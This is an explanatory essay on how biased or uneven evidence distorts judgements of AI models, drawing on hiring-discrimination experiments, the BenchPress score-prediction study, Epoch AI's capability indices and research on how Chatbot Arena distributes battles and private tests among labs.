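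Working out what the qualification implies is hard, so some employers may simply have been confused. The second experiment used simpler evidence. Campos-Mercade and Mengel asked 515 online evaluators to estimate the chance that a candidate was in the top half on a maths and logic test. Evaluators saw five signals about each candidate, each right 70% of the time. Before seeing any, they gave men a 52% chance on average and women 43%. Five positive signals should raise 52% to 98.7% and 43% to 98.1%, almost closing the gap. But evaluators reacted to each signal only about 70% as strongly as they should have. After five positive signals, the gap between their estimates for men and women was ten times the correct size.

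Evaluators then hired women about 7 percentage points less often than men, although the researchers had matched the men and women on test performance. In a rough calculation, Campos-Mercade and Mengel attribute 40% of this gap to correct reasoning from the evaluators' starting beliefs and 40% to reasoning errors, mainly reacting too weakly to the signals. They couldn't explain the remaining 20%, which may reflect a preference for men.

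### How true facts create false averages

Those starting beliefs may have been mistaken too. *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Hagmann, Sajons and Tinsley, 2025) reports four experiments with 9,002 participants, which found that accurate information about top performers can mislead people when one group is larger than another. If 80 of 100 candidates are men, and men and women are equally good, about 8 of the top 10 will be men because there are more of them. Participants who learned this kind of fact underestimated the smaller group and became less likely to hire women, even though men and women had performed equally well. In another experiment, participants became less likely to hire non-White candidates who had performed better.

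"Base-rate neglect" often means giving too little weight to a group's average, as the participants who watched dots did. Here, people neglect the group's share of the pool and so arrive at a false average. Hagmann and colleagues found that letting participants choose their information didn't help, because they disproportionately asked for facts about top performers.

Campos-Mercade and Mengel told their evaluators that 65% of top performers were men. But 67% of the 93 people in the candidate pool were men, so the 65% figure was no reason to rate women lower. Part of the hiring gap that the paper attributes to correct reasoning probably began with evaluators mistakenly taking that figure as a sign that women were weaker candidates.

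Leaderboards can lead readers to make the same error. A lab with seven of the top ten models may build better models than its rivals, or it may just release more of them. The lab's average over all its releases would help show which is true, but a list of the top ten doesn't include it.

### When unequal attention pays

Unequal attention isn't necessarily a mistake. Economists call it "rational inattention" when people decide how closely to look at something by weighing the likely benefit against the effort. Bartoš and colleagues use this idea to explain the behavior of the landlords and employers they studied, assuming that evaluators already believe the groups differ. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) shows mathematically that unequal attention can also arise between groups that start out identical, and that it can be the evaluator's most profitable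 choice.

In their model, an employer promotes one of two workers, Michael and Wendy. In a worked example, a worker who works hard is productive 80% of the time, and one who doesn't is productive 60% of the time. Suppose the employer expects only Michael to work hard. Promoting him without checking would yield a productive worker 80% of the time, and perfect information about both would raise this to 92%. If checking takes moderate effort, the employer does best to look mainly for signs that Wendy is clearly better. Wendy then gets the promotion 91% of the time when she is more productive than Michael, but only 26% of the time when they are equally productive. The employer still promotes a productive worker 90% of the time, with much less effort than a close comparison would take.

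This arrangement can sustain itself. Working hard rather than slacking off would raise Wendy's chance of promotion by 8.1 percentage points and Michael's by 9.8. If hard work is worth it only for a gain of at least 9 points, Michael works hard and Wendy doesn't, as the employer expected.

This happens only when checking is moderately difficult. The employer compares both workers carefully when checking takes almost no effort, so both work hard, but notices so little when checking is very difficult that neither does. Making a very difficult check somewhat easier can therefore create unequal treatment, which disappears once checking becomes easy enough.

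The result also depends on workers competing for a single promotion. Echenique and Li find that identical workers generally wouldn't receive unequal attention if the employer dealt with each one separately. Their theory therefore doesn't explain the hiring experiment, where any number of candidates could pass and a signal cost far less than it was worth. It would better fit a company choosing between models from two labs, where each lab bases its investment on whether the company is likely to notice an improvement.

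### Telling the explanations apart

To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many tests each family received and how evaluators changed their estimates after seeing the results. The patterns to look for are:

| Explanation | Tests per family | Estimates after the same results | Revealing change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little testing of everyone | Similar, but too few | Close to the correct blend | Compulsory tests mostly help atypical models |
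| Unequal attention | Different | Close to the correct blend | The neglected family changes when the aim is to reject the worst |
| Contrast between families | Can be equal | Too far apart | The bias goes when evaluators learn the family last |
| Weak reaction to evidence | Can be equal | Too close to the family average | The error is largest after strong evidence |
| False family average | Can be equal | Pulled towards the false average | The error is largest after weak evidence |

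The last two rows are easy to confuse because in both cases evaluators underrate good models from a family with a poor reputation. Campos-Mercade and Mengel point out that the amount of evidence helps tell the two cases apart. Good evidence should correct a false belief about the family's average if people react to it properly, so an error that persists after many accurate tests suggests that they don't. In that case, a fixed rule for turning scores into decisions would help more than further testing.

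Test counts also can't show whether unequal attention is a mistake, because that depends on whether the skipped tests were worth doing. Bartoš and colleagues found that most landlords didn't visit the applicant's website, although it was free and one click away. They couldn't tell whether this was a mistake, because they didn't know how much a landlord gains from a better tenant or loses by spending a minute on the site.

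## Predicting a model's scores from other models

People in the hiring experiment who skipped the evidence about a candidate relied on the group average instead. Someone who skips a benchmark can do better by estimating the missing score from the model's other scores and other models' scores. If these estimates are accurate, some benchmarks aren't worth running, and skipping them doesn't mean testing too little. But if the estimates work only because a lab's models resemble each other, they will underrate a strong model from a weak lab, just as the group average underrated strong candidates from weak groups.

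BenchPress, a tool from Microsoft Research, estimates a model's scores from public scores, including those of other models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) explains how it works and tests whether its predictions get worse without scores from the developer's other models.

### A table with most of its scores missing

Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered scores up to May 2026 from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. Their table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of its cells had a score. After merging near-duplicates, they kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, filling 23% of the smaller table, with an average of 31 scores per model.

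The models come from 13 developers. OpenAI has 20 models, Google has 12, and Anthropic and Alibaba have 11 each, while Cohere, ByteDance and Mistral have one each. Some models have far more scores than others, and the scores come from different test setups, so some of the prediction error is noise in the scores.

The researchers kept only one version of each model, such as the one with the highest reasoning effort. Otherwise BenchPress could have filled in a missing score by copying the score of an almost identical version, which would have made the test too easy.

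### Two numbers for each model

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. When Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, the median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model capture most of this pattern. Each benchmark also has two numbers, which measure how strongly each of the model's numbers affects the score. Multiplying each of the model's numbers by the benchmark's matching number and adding the two results gives an estimate of any score in the table. Mathematicians call a table that works this way "rank 2".

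To choose how many numbers to use for each model, the researchers hid some known scores and tried to recover them with one number, then two, then three, and so on. Two gave the smallest error. They also removed the newest 17 models together, so that BenchPress couldn't predict one new release from another, and two numbers still worked best on the scale BenchPress uses.

In small parts of the table with no missing scores, two numbers accounted for 91% to 98% of the differences between models. This is weaker evidence because one of these parts had only four benchmarks and another only six models. Two numbers will account for much of the variation in a table that small even if the pattern doesn't hold more widely.

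One of the two numbers measures general ability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have the highest values, and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the lowest. The other number measures what kind of task a model is relatively good at, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. This number doesn't track general ability: Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above the much stronger GPT-5.5. Four of the five models nearest the coding end are Claude models, although the calculation didn't use developers' names.

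General ability matters most here partly because the table includes both very weak and very strong models. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, which makes scores on different benchmarks look more closely correlated than they would among models of similar age. A company usually chooses between a few good models, whose general ability may differ very little, so their particular strengths matter more than the 91% to 98% figure suggests.

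### How BenchPress makes a prediction

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to its log-odds, ln(s/(100 − s)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. It then calculates how many standard deviations (typical distances from the average) each converted score is above or below the benchmark's average. We can call this number the model's standing on the benchmark.

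The predicted standing on a benchmark the model hasn't taken is:

predicted standing = model's average standing on its known benchmarks + correction

where

correction = (a₁ × b₁) + (a₂ × b₂)

The a's belong to the model and the b's to the benchmark. The published formula also includes the averages of the whole table and of the benchmark, but both are zero after the conversion to standings. A model's average standing already reflects most of its general ability, so the correction mainly adjusts for its strengths and weaknesses.

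BenchPress starts with random values for the a's and b's. It holds the b's fixed while it finds the a's that best fit the known scores, then holds the a's fixed while it improves the b's, and keeps alternating. A penalty on large values prevents big corrections based on little evidence. BenchPress repeats this process from ten random starting points and averages the results.

In an invented example, the average score on a mathematics benchmark is 0.41 in log-odds, equivalent to 60%, and the standard deviation is 1. A new model's known scores are on average 0.8 standard deviations above the benchmark averages. Without a correction, its predicted log-odds would be 1.21, or 77%. If the model, like some earlier ones, has so far done better in coding than in mathematics, and BenchPress therefore applies a correction of −0.3, the prediction falls to 0.91, or 71%.

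The formula doesn't include the model's developer, lineage or architecture. Another model from the same family affects the prediction only through its scores, just as a model from a competing developer does.

The formula also gives the model's average standing full weight, even when it comes from a single score. In that case the correction is zero, and BenchPress predicts the same standing on every other benchmark. The blending rule from hiring would move such an uncertain estimate towards the family average. BenchPress therefore gives individual evidence too much weight, the opposite mistake from that of the evaluators who ignored it.

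### How many of its own scores a new model needs

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the error was 4.4 points.

A new release is harder to predict because it has few scores and BenchPress can learn only from older models. The researchers simulated this for 27 models released over roughly the whole of 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, they kept only the models released before it, revealed one, five or ten of its scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median error fell from 9.20 points with one score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

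The last figure is too optimistic because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 known scores. With ten revealed, the median of all 21 errors was simply the smallest of the 11 real ones, so its reported error of 0.5 points reflects BenchPress's best prediction for the model instead of a typical one. The published results for each model show how much this matters:

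| Own scores revealed | Median error, all 27 models | Ten models with 40 or more known scores | Ten models with fewer than 30 known scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

A more realistic error after ten scores is therefore 4 points or a little more. Going from one score to five still improves the predictions a lot in both groups.

A few more scores for the new model also seem to improve predictions more than data from additional older models. With one score revealed, the median error was 9.2 points for the nine earliest models in the test, whose predictions drew on 23 to 34 older models, and 7.5 points for the nine latest, whose predictions drew on 48 to 59. The early and late models may also have differed in how hard they were to predict. Revealing four more of a model's own scores roughly halved the error.

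Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend five benchmarks that together predict a model's whole set of scores with a median error of 3.93 points. They are GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (both hard academic exams), MMLU-Pro, the programming-contest rating Codeforces, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. A cheaper set gives an error of 4.55 points. Both figures include the measured scores, which count as perfect predictions. They also chose the benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, so both sets may do worse on future models.

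### Predicted scores and the order of models

A prediction that is 4 points off may still put two models in the right order. To measure misranking, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took pairs of models with known scores on the same benchmark, replaced at least one score with a prediction, and checked whether the same model still scored higher. It did in 83.8% of pairs that weren't tied, and in 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

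Close pairs did much worse. About 23% of the pairs were less than five points apart, and the published figures imply that BenchPress got only about 56% of these right, little better than tossing a coin. (This is a rough estimate, because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks.)

Buyers often have to choose between such close pairs, since they mostly compare the best few models. In another test, the researchers used the predictions to list the top tenth of models on each benchmark. The typical list included 72% of the models that were actually in the top tenth. BenchPress is therefore useful for ruling out models that are clearly too weak, but a company choosing between two good ones would usually need to test them.

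### Removing a model's siblings

To test whether BenchPress depends on family resemblance, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's scores, removed all other models from the same developer and predicted the hidden scores again. They repeated this for each model and checked whether the errors had mostly moved in one direction.

The researchers measured error both as a percentage of the true score and in points. The p-value, the chance of seeing a shift at least this consistent if siblings made no difference, was 0.011 for percentage error and 0.094 for error in points. They had set their threshold at 0.01, so neither result was significant. A strict threshold is sensible for a study with 32 such tests, because the usual 0.05 would produce one or two false alarms on average.

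By contrast, the predictions became significantly worse when the researchers removed all models, from any developer, whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target's on shared benchmarks. The p-values were below 0.001 for percentage error and 0.004 for points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that BenchPress relies on similar patterns of scores, not on who developed the model.

That is a fair description of how BenchPress works, but it doesn't show that family carries no information. The researchers note that a non-significant result can mean either that a factor has no effect or that the sample is too small to detect one. The p-value for removing siblings was 0.011, which is close to the threshold. If siblings made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about once in 90 tries. The researchers also didn't test whether removing close matches hurt predictions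 more than removing siblings did, and we can't conclude that it did just because one result was significant and the other wasn't.

Some models also had few or no siblings to remove. Three had none, so the test changed nothing for them, and xAI's three models had only two each. Siblings could also help with some predictions and hurt others, in which case removing them wouldn't consistently raise or lower the errors.

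Even without OpenAI's other models, BenchPress can predict GPT-5's scores from Claude and Gemini models of similar strength. Siblings may therefore provide useful information that is also available from other labs' models. The other test removed close matches, which probably included many siblings, so it doesn't separate family resemblance from other kinds of similarity.

The main limitation is that each model kept half of its own scores, or about 15 on average. In the earlier invented example of a lab whose models typically differed by 6 points, one short test gave an individual weight of 0.5. Fifteen independent tests of that quality would raise it to 0.94, leaving only 6% for the family average, so even a very informative family would hardly matter. People are more likely to rely on a developer's reputation when a model has one score or none, and this experiment didn't test that case.

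A better test would reveal only one score and predict the others twice, once without the model's siblings and once without the same number of equally strong and recent models from other labs. If the predictions were worse without the siblings, family would have some predictive value of its own.

The test also defines a model's family only by its developer. The table includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by further training one of Meta's Llama models. Removing DeepSeek's other models leaves the Llama models in the table, so the test can't show whether shared lineage helps predict scores. The researchers say they didn't examine architecture or training methods either.

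The age of the comparison models mattered. Given three scores for each of the newest third of the models, BenchPress predicted their other scores better when it had learned from the middle third than from the oldest third (p = 0.002). A rival's recent model may therefore be a better guide to a lab's new model than the lab's own model from two years earlier.

### Models without a close match

BenchPress can't reliably predict a model's scores when their pattern is unlike any other in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list this as a limitation and suggest addressing it by adding information about the model's size, architecture and training data, which is similar to information about its family.

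Some models are much harder to predict than others, with the largest errors about 40 times the smallest. For 74 of the 84 models, the median error was below 15% of the true score. The other ten aren't necessarily models that are surprising for their lab, such as a strong model from a weak lab. If a little-known lab releases a model that scores much like GPT-5, people may underrate it, but BenchPress has plenty of similar models to compare it with. A model from a famous lab could be much harder for BenchPress to predict if it has an unusual mixture of strengths.

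The researchers also built a way to estimate which predictions are safe, based on how much different prediction methods disagree and how much relevant data the table contains. Among the 20% of predictions rated safest, the median error was 1.83 points. Across all predictions, however, a range that contained the true score 90% of the time was about 27 points wide. If a company's current model scores above the top of another model's predicted range, testing that other model is unlikely to change the company's choice, so the company can probably skip the test.

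Running a benchmark can show where a model fails or whether the questions were in its training data, which a predicted score can't show. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't claim that predictable benchmarks are unnecessary.

### What real names add

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked a language model, GPT-5.5, to predict the hidden scores. For each prediction, they gave GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and the scores of the five models most similar to the target. One version of the prompt used the real names of the models and benchmarks, and the other used labels such as "Benchmark A".

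With names hidden, GPT-5.5's median error was 4.70 points, about the same as BenchPress's 4.63. Showing the names reduced its error by about a quarter, to 3.50 points, so they provided useful information that wasn't in the scores GPT-5.5 received.

That information may have had little to do with family. GPT-5.5 may have relied on training data about what each benchmark measures, or reproduced the actual score from that data, since the scores were public. The researchers changed the names of models and benchmarks together, so they can't separate these effects. The version with real names was also the only one that described each benchmark's scoring scale.

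Researchers could isolate the effect of family by using models released after GPT-5.5's training ended, keeping the benchmark names visible, and revealing only each model's developer. If the predictions still improved, the developer's name would be useful for more than recalling old scores.

### What a Claude model's family predicts

Family seems to be a better guide to which tasks a model is good at. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, looks for patterns that remain after accounting for general ability. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of benchmarks on which models differ most. General ability accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The next pattern combined good scores on computer-use and office tasks with poor scores on vision and very hard mathematics.

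A colleague of the post's author recognized this pattern as Claude's. The five models that fitted it best were all Claude models, including Claude Opus 4 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the five that fitted it worst were all from OpenAI. As in BenchPress's table, the calculation didn't use the developers' names. Epoch suggests that Anthropic built its models this way deliberately because it was focusing on coding agents.

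The pattern was only borderline significant, and the way Epoch filled in missing scores may have strengthened it. Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model were often other Claude models, this method would make Claude models look more alike than they are. But two of the three main findings, strength in practical tasks and weakness in mathematics, reappeared in later work that didn't fill in scores this way.

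That later work, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), compares each Claude model's overall index value with its separate values for software engineering and mathematics. As of May 2026, nearly every generation of Claude was above its overall level in software engineering. Claude models had been below their overall level in mathematics, but that gap seemed to be closing and was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

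Epoch calculates the index from a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. To calculate a model's mathematics value, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's D and α fixed and finds the C that best fits the model's mathematics scores alone. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. It does as well in mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with 160 overall, but less well elsewhere.

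These values can be noisy because Epoch requires only two benchmarks in a domain. They are also relative to other models, so a model with a low mathematics value is weak at mathematics for its overall level but may still be very good at it.

This kind of family information could help when a new model has few scores. If a new Claude model has only a coding score, BenchPress would predict the same standing in mathematics. Someone who knew the history of Claude models would predict a lower standing in mathematics, which until recently would usually have been right. Once the model has several scores in both subjects, those scores show the difference and the family's history adds little.

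The history can also go out of date quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, as recently as early 2026. Claude Fable 5, released later, scored 88%, and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. An evaluator who assumed that Claude models were still weak at mathematics would have wrongly ranked Fable 5 below GPT-5.5. Testing Fable 5 on a few hard mathematics problems would have corrected the mistake.

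### When the overall average gives the wrong order

Even a perfectly measured overall average can misrank models on a particular kind of task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (September 2026), Barry and Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall index value, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra's mathematics value of 170 was a record, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164.

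Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall, but Astra's software value was 2 points below its overall value, while Fable 5.1's was 3 points above. This put Fable 5.1 ahead by 3 points on software. An overall ranking gives the wrong order for a task whenever the weaker model's relative advantage on that task (here, 5 points) exceeds the stronger model's overall lead (here, 2 points).

The overall ranking is therefore most likely to mislead when models are close, which is common at the top. If Astra had led by 20 points overall, the same strengths and weaknesses wouldn't have changed the order. More testing on the same mixture of benchmarks would only measure the overall average more precisely, so a company that wants a coding assistant needs scores from coding tasks.

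Specialized models are an extreme case. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that they may get low overall scores despite being very good in their own field. A family average is even less specific to the task, because it combines different models as well as different subjects. A lab whose general-purpose models are mediocre could still make the best model for translating legal documents.

A model can also rank high overall and still not be good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest overall index values, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

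### Using family when scores are missing

Some prediction methods use a model's family directly. Sloth (2024) estimates a separate starting level for each family and assumes that larger size and more training data improve models in the same way in every family. PhyloLM (2024) compares the text models produce, builds a family tree from the similarities and uses the tree to predict benchmark scores.

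A more recent example, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each model instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The average model or human group in its data has only about six scores, which isn't enough to estimate four abilities reliably. When the researchers repeated the calculation, they got conflicting answers about what the four abilities were.

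They therefore added two assumptions. The first was that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones on every ability. The second was that each release in a series, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before, and by more if the gap between them is longer. The calculation could still rate a model below its predecessor if the data showed it was worse. With only the first assumption, the calculation still gave two conflicting answers, but with both, every run found the same four abilities.

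Together, the two assumptions also improved predictions of scores that the researchers had left out. They don't report how much each assumption contributed, so it isn't clear how much family helped. But the method uses a lab's record sensibly, as a trend that the model's own scores can override.

The eight benchmarks that best define the question-answering ability are so old that nobody had run them on a model released after mid-2024. The method's estimates of this ability in newer models therefore came from the assumption that each release improves on the last, and the researchers left the ability out of their forecasts. They recommend running the old benchmarks on current models.

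## Which labs' models get tested

Predictions improve a lot once a model has a few scores of its own, so it matters which models evaluators test. If they neglect less prominent labs, people will have to judge those labs' new models mostly by the labs' past records. Public data show that testing is very uneven, with much of it going to a few large companies' models. It is much harder to tell whether evaluators neglect other labs because they expect worse models from them.

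### How Chatbot Arena divides its battles

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn these "battles" into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which also ranks players in sports and games. It gives each model a strength, π, such that:

probability that A beats B = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

The operators can use this formula to compare two models that never met in a battle, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. A model's score becomes more precise as the model takes part in more battles.

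In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how the site distributes battles among models. They combined records of about two million battles with past versions of the leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of their models seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones.

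For each developer, they found the largest share of a single day's battles that any one of its models took part in:

| Developer | Highest daily share for one model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 34% |
| Google | 34% |
| xAI | 22% |
| Meta | 18% |
| Reka | 3% |

These peaks exaggerate the usual differences. If the researchers collected their battles evenly over the three months, they had only about 65 a day, so a model could reach a high share on one day by luck. A developer with many models also has more chances of a lucky day. But luck couldn't plausibly explain a gap as large as that between Reka and OpenAI.

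The totals are more informative. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. Large companies also had more models on the site, however, so these totals don't reveal how much testing a typical model received. The published figures allow a rough calculation by type of licence, if the models that aren't open are all proprietary:

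| Type of model | Models | Share of data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight (anyone can download the trained network) | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

An average proprietary model therefore got about 2.4 times as much data as a fully open-source one. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of battles, so the open-source model's score would be about one and a half times as uncertain. This disadvantage is real but far smaller than a ratio of 68 to 1 suggests.

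Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users like getting good answers. It also disputed an estimate that open models received only 8.8% of the data, putting the figure at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. The 8.8% figure leaves out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, and adding the two open categories in the table gives 38.6%.

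Showing the best models more often doesn't require any belief about families, but it isn't the best way to measure each model's quality. Arena's organisers had earlier proposed choosing the pairs of models whose results would most reduce uncertainty in the ranking, and Singh and colleagues recommend returning to that method. It would shift battles from well-known leaders whose scores are already precise to promising newcomers with few votes.

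### Private tests before release

Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under anonymous names. Singh and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rises to 43 if the separate leaderboard for image tasks is included. Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

Arena denies favouring large labs. It says that any developer can submit as many models as the site has capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. By its count, Cohere had nine pre-release models on the site in early 2025, including models for image tasks, which was two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Some of Cohere's were part of the study itself, but a lab's fame still doesn't fully explain how many models it tests privately.

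A lab that tests many versions and publishes only the best score can gain from luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so there is no evidence that the copies differed, but a lab could still have published the higher score.

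The margins on those two scores imply a typical error of about 11 points. If a lab submitted 27 identical copies of a model and their scores had errors of that size, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as users cast new votes after the release.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing many versions, but they report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The simulation is therefore good evidence that choosing the best score inflates it, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

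Private testing can also help a lab find a version that users actually prefer. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. A lab that tested only one version might have released the worse one, and more votes wouldn't remove the advantage of choosing the better one. So extra testing can make a lab's ranking higher as well as more precise, and the lab's family average on the leaderboard will rise too.

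A lab can also learn from the prompts it receives. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena notes that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't directly measure how human voters would respond. Still, the result gives some reason to suspect that heavily tested labs get better at Arena's questions in particular.

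### Models that stop getting tested

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones.

A retired model keeps its old results while the questions change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from about 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that was unusually good at Russian but left the site early would have had little chance to benefit from that change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the researchers removed one model halfway through, just as the second task became more common. Removing it also changed the order of the other three, because their scores still depended on their earlier battles against it.

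In its reply, Arena said it planned to mark retired models clearly and to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions before release. For developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel, it planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes. The label would warn readers that a score might be due partly to luck, but it wouldn't give less-tested models any more battles.

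### Gaps in public score tables

*Every Eval Ever* is a public database that gathers results from papers, leaderboards and testing software. By May 2026 it contained more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba made 23 of the 24 models with the most results in the database. Their list includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro twice each, under slightly different spellings.

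GPT-4o has 4,443 results, while the average model has about ten. But the 24 most popular models together account for less than 8% of all results in the database. Most of the other results come from thousands of models with only a few each.

These figures partly reflect how the database was built. About 71% of its results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, so the figures largely measure how often researchers included a model in a paper. Many papers may have run GPT-4o on the same few benchmarks, which would add results but little new information about the model. Batzner and colleagues warn that their coverage depends on which data were available.

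The same database includes much more even testing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, supplied 27,444 results, which is exactly six times 4,574. Six of the most common benchmarks in the database have about 4,574 results each, so Hugging Face most likely ran the same six tests on about 4,574 models. If so, a model from an unknown developer would have received as many of these tests as one from Meta.

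The smaller table behind BenchPress, the score-prediction tool, relies more on what developers choose to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with the release documents of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a few other widely discussed models. Whenever a document compared its model with a competitor, they added the competitor and searched its documents too. They then filled some of the gaps from public leaderboards. This is a sensible way to find scores, but it favours models that prominent labs choose to compare with their own. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented.

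They say in one place that about four in five scores come from the model developer's own materials, and in another that about half come from outside the model's developer. These figures seem to conflict, but both could be roughly true if the first includes scores that developers published for their competitors' models. In that case, around 30% of the scores would come from a rival's release, and a lab would miss out on these if its rivals didn't publish scores for its models.

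### When a model has too few scores to rank

Anyone who ranks models has to decide how to treat those with only a few scores. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks for its Capabilities Index, a rule it says is meant to keep the scores stable and fair. The index had 264 models and 59 benchmarks when Epoch AI published the current list.

The rule keeps one lucky result from putting a model at the top of the ranking. But it also leaves out a model with three excellent scores while including a mediocre one with four, so readers can't tell whether a missing model did badly or wasn't tested enough.

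Requiring a minimum number of scores also magnifies differences in testing. Suppose there are ten benchmarks, and evaluators run each one on 60% of a famous lab's models and 30% of an obscure lab's, choosing the models at random each time. With a minimum of four scores, about 95% of the famous lab's models would be ranked, compared with 35% of the obscure lab's. The famous lab's models get twice as many tests but are 2.7 times as likely to be ranked. With a minimum of six, they would be 13 times as likely (63% compared with 5%).

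BenchPress's minimum of 15 scores per model is stricter because Zeng and Papailiopoulos needed enough data to predict missing scores. Together with the minimum for benchmarks, it removed more than half of the 181 models left after merging duplicates. They had to apply the two minimums repeatedly, because removing an uncommon benchmark can leave a model with only 14 scores. A minimum of 20 per model would have left only 49 models.

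A minimum can make a little-known lab look better than it is. If people test only the lab's most promising models, its weaker ones stay out of the table and its average is too high. But any excellent models that go untested also stay out, so a buyer who relies on the table won't consider them.

Epoch could also introduce a family effect when it decides what to test. It says it concentrates on models that could plausibly be among the most capable, and it has to judge that before testing them. It doesn't say how much a lab's record influences that judgement. Of the 59 benchmarks, Epoch runs 13 itself and takes 32 from independent leaderboards. The other 14 use scores reported by developers and are mostly older tests, such as MMLU. A new model from a little-known lab therefore needs Epoch or an independent leaderboard to test it.

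Epoch uses independent results, which is valuable because they appear whether or not they are favorable to the developer. But when a model has several scores on one benchmark from different settings, Epoch keeps the highest to capture the best the model can do. A model that evaluators have tried in more settings therefore has more chances of a high score.

### Other reasons for uneven testing

People might test some labs' models more often without believing those models are better. GPT-4o has almost ten times as many results in *Every Eval Ever* as GPT-5, although OpenAI made both. GPT-4o is more than a year older, so researchers have had longer to test it, and they may have kept including it so that readers could compare new results with old ones.

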